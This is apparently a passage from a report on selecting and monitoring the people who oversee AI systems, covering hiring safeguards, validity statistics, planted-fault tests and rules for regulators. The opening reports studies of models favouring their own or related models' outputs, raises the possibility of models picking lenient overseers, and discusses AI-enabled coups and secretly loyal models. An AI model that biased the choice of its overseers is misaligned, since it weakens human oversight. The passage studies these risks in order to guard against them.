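The experiments so far have not shown any model choosing lenient overseers on purpose, and habits of style and training could explain their results. The results still give developers good reason to keep models out of decisions about who oversees them.

### Leaders who want loyal staff

A person could also use the same tools deliberately, which requires fewer assumptions because some leaders have always preferred loyal subordinates. Davidson and colleagues' *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could remove this restraint by letting a leader replace them with systems loyal to him alone. The paper's particular concern is the heads of AI projects, who could also have secret loyalties built into later models.

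Using AI to choose loyal people could be an earlier and cheaper step. A chief executive can't read everything that 5,000 employees write at work, but a model could read it and rank them by how often they question him. He could then appoint those who question him least to the safety committee and describe the ranking as a measure of "alignment with company values". There is no public evidence that an AI developer has done this.

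Permission controls would not stop an administrator from giving an improper instruction, because he would have permission to give it. When Roy and colleagues gave models both permission rules and marked requests, three of the four models obeyed every authorised request, including requests to reject a candidate who met all the requirements. The controls worked as designed, and the researchers point out that a company must separately decide whether an administrator's instruction is legitimate.

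Forethought recommends rules against helping with coups, security that holds even against senior executives, and audits for secret loyalties. A similar rule for hiring would forbid any model from scoring staff on personal loyalty. Someone the chief executive can't dismiss should be able to see what managers have asked the hiring system to do.

### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to bar a model from ranking candidates who would oversee it. The ban should also cover closely related models, since Gemini 3.5 Flash favoured letters written by Gemini 3 Flash almost as much as its own when it saw no CV. A developer could go further and use no AI ranking for these posts. If 200 people apply and two assessors each spend ten minutes on every application, each assessor needs about 33 hours, which is little time for a post this important. The rule is hard to enforce, however, because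 a busy assessor can paste a CV into a chatbot without telling anyone.

A second system from another supplier could expose a preference that only one company's models have, but it would be less useful for finding faults that different companies' models share. The seven models that marked down sceptics came from four companies, so checking one against another could have confirmed the mistake. People should therefore review a sample of the cases where the systems agree, as well as every case where they disagree.

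Fixing the scoring key in advance stops a manager or a model from changing the standard after seeing who applied. But the same score may mean different things when it comes from different models. Across the four models that Roy and colleagues tested, the pass mark that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100, so a developer that changes models has to set the pass mark again. If a model wrote the key, fixing it in advance also locks in any bias it contains.

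Changing the instructions may help, but the results are uneven. When Xu and colleagues told models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a summary, GPT-4o's preference for its own work fell from 82 points to 61. Adding the votes of two small models with little self-preference reduced it to 30. Mao and colleagues had GPT-4o score skills separately from attitudes to AI. This narrowed the trusting candidate's lead over the sceptic, but the lead of a candidate who never mentioned AI rose from 13 to 63.

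Human panels can catch errors if they see the original CV, test answers and references. They should record their own judgments before they see any AI recommendation, because people readily follow biased advice. The developer should also keep separate records of the evidence, the model's assessment and any exceptions, so that a reviewer can tell whether a candidate was rejected because of their qualifications or because someone intervened. Panels can also be prejudiced, and a panel of the chief executive's allies would add little protection.

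Software can process thousands of invented candidates in a day, so auditing it with matched applications is cheap. For oversight posts, the pairs should differ in attitude as well as name. For example, one candidate might describe reporting a finding to their manager's superiors, while the other describes settling it quietly. The audit has to cover the whole process, including what people do with the model's advice, and the developer should repeat it whenever the model or its instructions change.

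An audit tests only the differences its designers thought to vary. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* describes a hiring simulation by Princeton and University of Chicago researchers in which models developed new stereotypes. To look for preferences nobody predicted, the developer could have people score a random sample of the real candidates the system rejected.

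## Designing selection and monitoring for an oversight post

Suppose a frontier developer wants to appoint five release reviewers from 200 applicants. Each reviewer will read the safety evidence on new models and can block a release until the company answers her objections. The developer and its numbers are invented, but the validity estimates come from published research.

### From the job to the conduct

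The developer starts with a job analysis, a detailed study of what the work involves. Two analysts, one from outside the company, interview current reviewers and read old release files, including some in which a reviewer missed or hid a fault. They then describe the conduct they want to predict, specifically enough that someone could later check whether it occurred.

| Conduct | How to look for it in candidates | How to measure it in the post |
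|---|---|---|
| Finds faults in the evidence | Work sample | Share of planted faults she finds |
| Reports every relevant test run | Work sample | Comparison of her reports with the test logs |
| Keeps a sound objection under pressure | Interview, role-play, former colleagues | Objections she drops without new evidence |
| Declares conflicts of interest | Application form, background check | Undeclared interests that come to light |

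The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) points out that validating a screening method is conceptually straightforward only once there is an adequate measure of later conduct. Choosing the measures before hiring anyone at least prevents the developer from later defining good conduct as what its favourite reviewers did.

The table leaves out theft and espionage because they are too rare to validate a test against. Background checks, limits on access and two-person rules have to deal with those.

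### Comparing the methods

Sackett and colleagues estimated how well each method predicts overall job performance. The right-hand column shows the validity each method should exceed in about nine out of ten settings.

| Method | Average validity | Low-end validity |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Life-history questionnaire | 0.38 | 0.26 |
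| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 0.05 |

None of these figures is for betrayal or even honesty, and a reviewer might get a poor performance rating for blocking a launch.

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers on fixed scales. Unstructured conversations have an average validity of only 0.19, and years of job experience only 0.07. The validity of structured interviews still varies considerably between settings, and Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer might prefer a method with higher validity in the settings where it performs worst. That would favour the life-history questionnaire, which asks about past experiences and gives most credit to the answers that good workers gave. But building its scoring key requires data on many past reviewers, which no developer has.

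A work sample gives candidates a piece of the real job. It suits this post well, but White candidates score on average 0.67 standard deviations higher than Black candidates on work samples, compared with 0.23 on structured interviews. The developer should therefore expect to justify its work sample, and should leave out anything the job does not require.

Interviews and situational judgment tests can measure very different qualities, such as technical skill, charm or willingness to deliver bad news, depending on the questions. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), a commentary on the revised estimates, stresses this distinction between methods and the qualities they assess.

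### Weighting an interview and an integrity test

Two methods can predict better together than either does alone, provided they don't measure the same thing. If the developer converts both sets of scores to standard scores and adds them up with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the validity of the total is:

*R* = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂) / √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + 2*w*₁*w*₂*r*₁₂)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the validities of the two methods, and *r*₁₂ is the correlation between their scores. In a table of correlations that Philip Roth and colleagues published in 2011, *r*₁₂ is −0.02 for structured interviews and integrity tests, so scores on one barely predict scores on the other. With equal weights, the combined validity is (0.42 + 0.31) / √(2 − 0.04) = 0.73 / 1.4 ≈ 0.52.

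That is a useful improvement on 0.42, but it depends on the integrity test performing as well as its average of 0.31. The lower of the two estimates behind that average was 0.18.

| True validity of the integrity test | Interview alone | Equal weights | Interview counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

If the interview and the integrity test have equal weight, a bad integrity test makes selection worse than using no test. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017) finds more generally that, in some settings, a second method adds nothing to validity or even lowers it when employers use equal weights or a series of pass marks. The developer should give the interview double weight, because this limits the damage if the integrity test is bad and makes selection hardly any worse if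 the test is good.

It should also fix the weights before it sees anyone's scores. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2008), in *Validity and adverse impact potential of predictor composite formation*, suggest that this may be easier to defend in court than choosing weights afterwards. They also show that an employer can give up some validity for a fairer result. In their example, which combined an interview with a mental ability test, the weights that predicted best gave a validity of 0.61, and minority candidates passed at 27% of the majority rate. Moving more weight to the interview lowered validity to 0.55 and raised that ratio to 43%. The example used old estimates that overstated the validity of ability tests, so the real loss is probably smaller.

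A situational judgment test (SJT) would add little to the combined prediction. When Sackett and colleagues calculated the best weights for combining six methods, the SJT's weight was −0.13. The other methods had already captured most of what the SJT could predict, so the negative weight doesn't mean that good judgment harms performance. This is another reason to use the dilemmas to train new reviewers instead.

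### From 200 applicants to five reviewers

| Stage | Candidates | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 200 | Two assessors check essential skills and declared interests |
| Work sample | 120 | Candidates spend three supervised hours on a release file with planted faults |
| Interview and integrity test | 60 | A panel interviews each candidate, who also takes the test under supervision |
| Checks | 12 | Investigators check backgrounds and talk to former colleagues |
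| Decision | 10 | The panel appoints five people and keeps a reserve list |

The quicker and less intrusive stages come first. Two assessors can each mark a work sample in half an hour, which comes to 120 hours for 120 candidates. Three interviewers who spend 90 minutes on each of 60 candidates need 270 hours, and interviewing all 200 would take 900. Background checks come late because they intrude most on privacy, and there is no reason to read the bank records of candidates whose work samples show they can't find a fault in a safety report.

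When candidates must pass each stage to reach the next, someone who would have been superb at the interview may never reach it. Half of those who take the work sample therefore pass, although the panel could fill the posts from far fewer.

In the work sample, the candidate receives a draft safety report and the logs behind it. The report omits two bad test runs and draws one conclusion that the data don't support. After two hours, an actor playing the product manager phones the candidate, disputes a finding and asks her to remove it. For half of the candidates, the manager has good evidence that the finding is wrong, so refusing to change anything earns no credit. Assessors score each candidate's final written work without knowing her name.

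The interviewers ask every candidate to describe a time when she found a problem that other people wanted to ignore. They give 1 point if she dropped it when someone objected, 3 if she recorded it but told nobody who could act, and 5 if she listened to the objections, tested them and took the problem to someone who could fix it. A candidate whose past work is secret can change the details, and one who has never faced such a problem gets a hypothetical one.

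Each panel member records scores before the discussion, and no AI model ranks the candidates. The integrity test counts for a third of the combined score, but no one is rejected for a low result on it alone. The panel appoints in order of score unless the checks turn up a specific reason not to, which the panel must write down.

A rejected candidate can see her scores and the reasons, correct factual errors and ask for a second marking. Someone who did not sit on the panel hears the appeal and can consider circumstances as well as facts. If the appeal succeeds after the posts are full, she goes to the top of the reserve list. The developer can also use appeals to find its own mistakes, since a stage that produces many successful appeals probably needs repair.

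### How many people a validation study needs

The developer would like to know whether its methods work on its own reviewers. The usual standard for such a study is an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. The number of people it needs is approximately:

*n* = (2.8 / arctanh *r*)² + 3

Detecting a correlation of 0.15 takes about 350 people, and detecting one of 0.32 takes about 75. A developer that appoints five reviewers a year would need 70 years to reach 350 people and 15 years to reach 75.

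Those figures apply when everyone receives a graded conduct score. If the outcome is a rare yes-or-no event, each person provides much less information. The next table covers such events, on the assumption that people's tendency toward the event follows a bell curve and the event occurs only at the extreme end.

| Outcome | People needed at validity 0.32 | People needed at validity 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
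| Graded score for everyone | 75 | 350 |
| Event affecting 3 in 100 | 480 | 2,200 |
| Event affecting 1 in 100 | 1,070 | 4,900 |
| Event affecting 1 in 1,000 | 6,750 | 31,000 |

Range restriction makes a correlation harder to detect. If the developer chose its five reviewers from the 200 purely by their scores on one test, a correlation of 0.32 among all applicants would shrink to about 0.11 among those hired, and detecting it would take about 600 people instead of 75. The correlation shrinks less when the developer selects people mostly by other methods. *Corrected Formulas for Computing Sample Sizes Under Indirect Range Restriction* found that studies in that situation usually need substantially fewer people than studies of a test that was itself used to select them.

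A small study can still adjust the published estimate. Sackett and colleagues mention a Bayesian approach, which combines general and local evidence according to how precise each is. Suppose 40 reviewers have taken an integrity test, and its correlation with their conduct is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.16. The published average is 0.31, with a spread of 0.20 between settings. The local result is somewhat more precise, so it gets about 61% of the weight, giving a combined estimate of 0.18. That would be a good reason to rely less on the test, but not to declare it useless.

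### Whether developers should pool their data

If ten organisations, including developers, evaluation groups and regulators, each appointed five reviewers a year, measured their conduct in the same way and pooled the results, they would have data on 75 people after 18 months and 350 after seven years. Pooling is probably the only way to find out within a decade whether any of these methods works for AI oversight. It would also make it harder for a company to publicise a favourable result from its own staff and leave out the others.

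There are serious objections, though, to companies pooling their records and test questions. Companies may disagree about what counts as misconduct, as the OpenAI dismissals showed, and averaging their records would hide the disagreement. A shared set of test questions would leak sooner than ten separate sets, and one leak would make it useless to every company. The worst danger is that a research database becomes a blacklist, so that one bad score or one quarrel with a manager could shut an engineer out of every company. Competitors that exchange information about staff may also break competition or privacy law.

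An independent research body could avoid most of this by collecting scores and outcomes under code numbers and publishing only group results. It would have to bar employers from asking about individuals. The organisations would also have to agree on a few outcomes to record, such as the share of planted faults a reviewer finds, and leave out disputed dismissals. Pooling data on those terms is worth the trouble, but pooling names isn't, at least for people who only write and review safety reports.

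### What airports learned from planting fake weapons

A planted case is a piece of work with a known fault, mixed in with real work. Airports have long used them. Their X-ray machines project stored images of bombs, guns and knives onto the pictures of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of bags. The screener presses a button if she suspects something, and the system immediately shows her whether the item was fake.

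In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) studied four years of this data from a European airport, covering 1,199,838 planted images and 728 screeners. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. Reliability is the share of the differences in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck.

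In the first six months, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, call for at least 0.8, which took 159 images, and ideally 0.9, which took 357. By the last six months, the number of images needed for each level had roughly doubled, to 189, 324 and 728. By then, screeners were finding more than nine in ten of the fakes, so their scores hardly differed. They may have become better at the job or just learned to recognise the images.

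Scores on the planted images predicted how well screeners caught real prohibited items. When the airport sent people through security carrying such items, screeners caught 79% of them, and the odds of catching one were nearly 50% higher for a screener whose score was one standard deviation better. This is unusually good evidence for a measure of conduct, although it comes from one airport and the system did not record false alarms. Earlier research was less consistent. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) advised employers to combine many results and use a large, representative set of images before judging anyone.

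### Planted cases for AI reviewers

A person who checks alerts about AI agents is in much the same position as an airport screener. If she handles 100 alerts a day and three are planted, she will have seen 100 planted alerts in about seven weeks. A release reviewer may see only ten files a year. Buser and colleagues found that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes when the number of cases changes by a factor *k*:

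new reliability = *k* × old reliability / (1 + (*k* − 1) × old reliability)

If a test of 100 cases has a reliability of 0.7, a test of 10 cases has a reliability of 0.07 / 0.37, or about 0.19. About four-fifths of the variation in reviewers' scores would then be luck. Nobody has published reliability figures for AI safety reports, and they could be higher or lower than those for baggage screening. Until someone does, a developer should use a few planted files to learn what its reviewers tend to miss as a group, and should not discipline individuals over the results.

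The developer could get more information from each file by planting ten small faults in it instead of one. Some files should have no planted faults, so that a reviewer who objects to everything doesn't get a perfect score. The developer should replace faults that nearly everyone finds, since the airport's experience suggests that easy cases stop showing differences between people.

Planted faults can make people careless about real ones. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns a bag contained no planted image may wrongly assume the bag is safe. A release reviewer who finds what she takes to be the planted fault might likewise stop reading. The developer should reveal the answers only after she has submitted the whole report. An outside body should write the cases and keep the answer key, because a product manager who knew which files were fake could warn a friend. That body must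 also remove the fake files before anyone uses them in a real decision.

Tests with planted faults measure a reviewer's care and skill. A reviewer who finds every fault in a private test may still yield to pressure when a real launch depends on her decision.

### Objections and conflicts of interest

A record of objections can help measure whether reviewers back down. The developer should log every objection, what happened to it, who overruled it and whether later events proved it right. It should also log objections that reviewers drafted but then withdrew, and their reasons.

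A low objection rate proves little by itself. Suppose one release in five deserves an objection. A good reviewer who sees 12 releases has a 7% chance (0.8¹²) of finding nothing to object to, so in a team of 15 about one would have a blank record through luck. Over 24 releases the chance falls to 0.5%, so a blank record would justify a closer look at the reviewer's files. Setting a target for objections would be a mistake, because reviewers would meet it with trivial complaints.

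The whole team's rate of objections may reveal more than any individual's. If objections fall by half in the month before a major launch and recover afterwards, the likely cause is pressure from managers. The board and an outside body should see these figures, because the managers who applied the pressure won't want to report it.

Conflicts of interest are easier to check. Each reviewer declares shares, outside work, job offers, and close friends or relatives on the teams she reviews, and updates the list within two weeks of any change. A reviewer with 10,000 of the company's shares would lose $50,000 if blocking a launch lowered the share price by $5. Declaring the shares does not remove the temptation to approve the launch, so the developer should pay reviewers in cash, or at least in shares they cannot sell for several years, and keep their bonuses independent of launch dates. It can also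 count how often audits find something a reviewer failed to declare. That count measures honesty more directly than a questionnaire does, although some omissions will be innocent.

### Choosing the choosers

A chief executive who picks the selection panel can indirectly pick the reviewers. A five-member panel could instead include two people from the company's safety and security teams, an occupational psychologist, a former inspector from an industry such as aviation, and an AI evaluator who has no contract with the company. There is some evidence for mixing professions. Sackett and colleagues cite a 1987 meta-analysis of assessment centres, where assessors watch candidates do a series of job simulations. The assessors' ratings predicted performance better when the group included both psychologists and managers than when it included only one of the two.

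A board committee with no executives on it should appoint the outside members from names that professional bodies and the regulator propose. The outside members need fixed terms, a fee that doesn't depend on their decisions, and protection from dismissal by the chief executive. None of them should own the company's shares. Three outsiders can still defer to the insiders, who know the work better. This is another reason for everyone to record scores before talking.

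The executives who can overrule a reviewer need screening at least as much as she does. An integrity test would reveal very little about an individual chief executive, and he has probably had years of practice at making a good impression. His record is a better guide. The board committee should commission confidential interviews with people who used to work for him about what happened to anyone who brought him bad news. It should also examine his investments and outside debts, and repeat these checks every few years.

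Screening works for an executive the board is about to appoint or promote, but it works badly for a founder who controls the votes, since nobody can turn him down. The company can only limit what he may do alone. It could require anyone who overrules a block on a release to give written reasons, get the board committee's agreement and send both to the regulator. This would apply only when a reviewer has found a serious problem, so the delay seems acceptable, though founders will object that it slows the company down in a race with less careful rivals.

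### Rules for regulators' staff

Officials who inspect developers need separate rules, and the developers should have no part in selecting them. A company that could reject inspectors on security grounds could use that power to exclude the most thorough ones. The government should vet the inspectors, and the developer should accept the result.

A future job probably tempts most officials more than a bribe does. An inspector on a civil service salary may hope to earn several times as much at the company she inspects, and that hope can soften her reports even if nobody offers her anything improper. US banking law addresses a similar problem by barring senior examiners, for one year after they leave the government, from working for a bank they examined. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule and add one for people moving the other way, so that a former OpenAI employee would not inspect OpenAI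 during her first two years at the regulator.

Longer bans on working for AI developers after leaving an oversight agency protect the public better but make recruitment harder. An engineer will hesitate to join an agency if she can't return to her profession for two years afterwards. The agency could limit the ban to companies she personally inspected and pay part of her salary while it lasts. It should also move inspectors to a different developer every few years, before they become friends with the staff they inspect, even though the agency loses some knowledge of how a company works with each move.

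Limits on shareholdings are simpler. US law already bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial stake, with exceptions for small holdings, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission bars many of its staff, their spouses and their minor children from owning shares in companies it regulates. An AI regulator should ban everyone who inspects developers or their main suppliers, or decides on penalties for them, from directly holding shares in those companies. It should allow broad index funds, since hardly anyone could save for retirement without owning some shares in the largest technology companies. The agency's head and the officials who appoint inspectors should follow the same rules.
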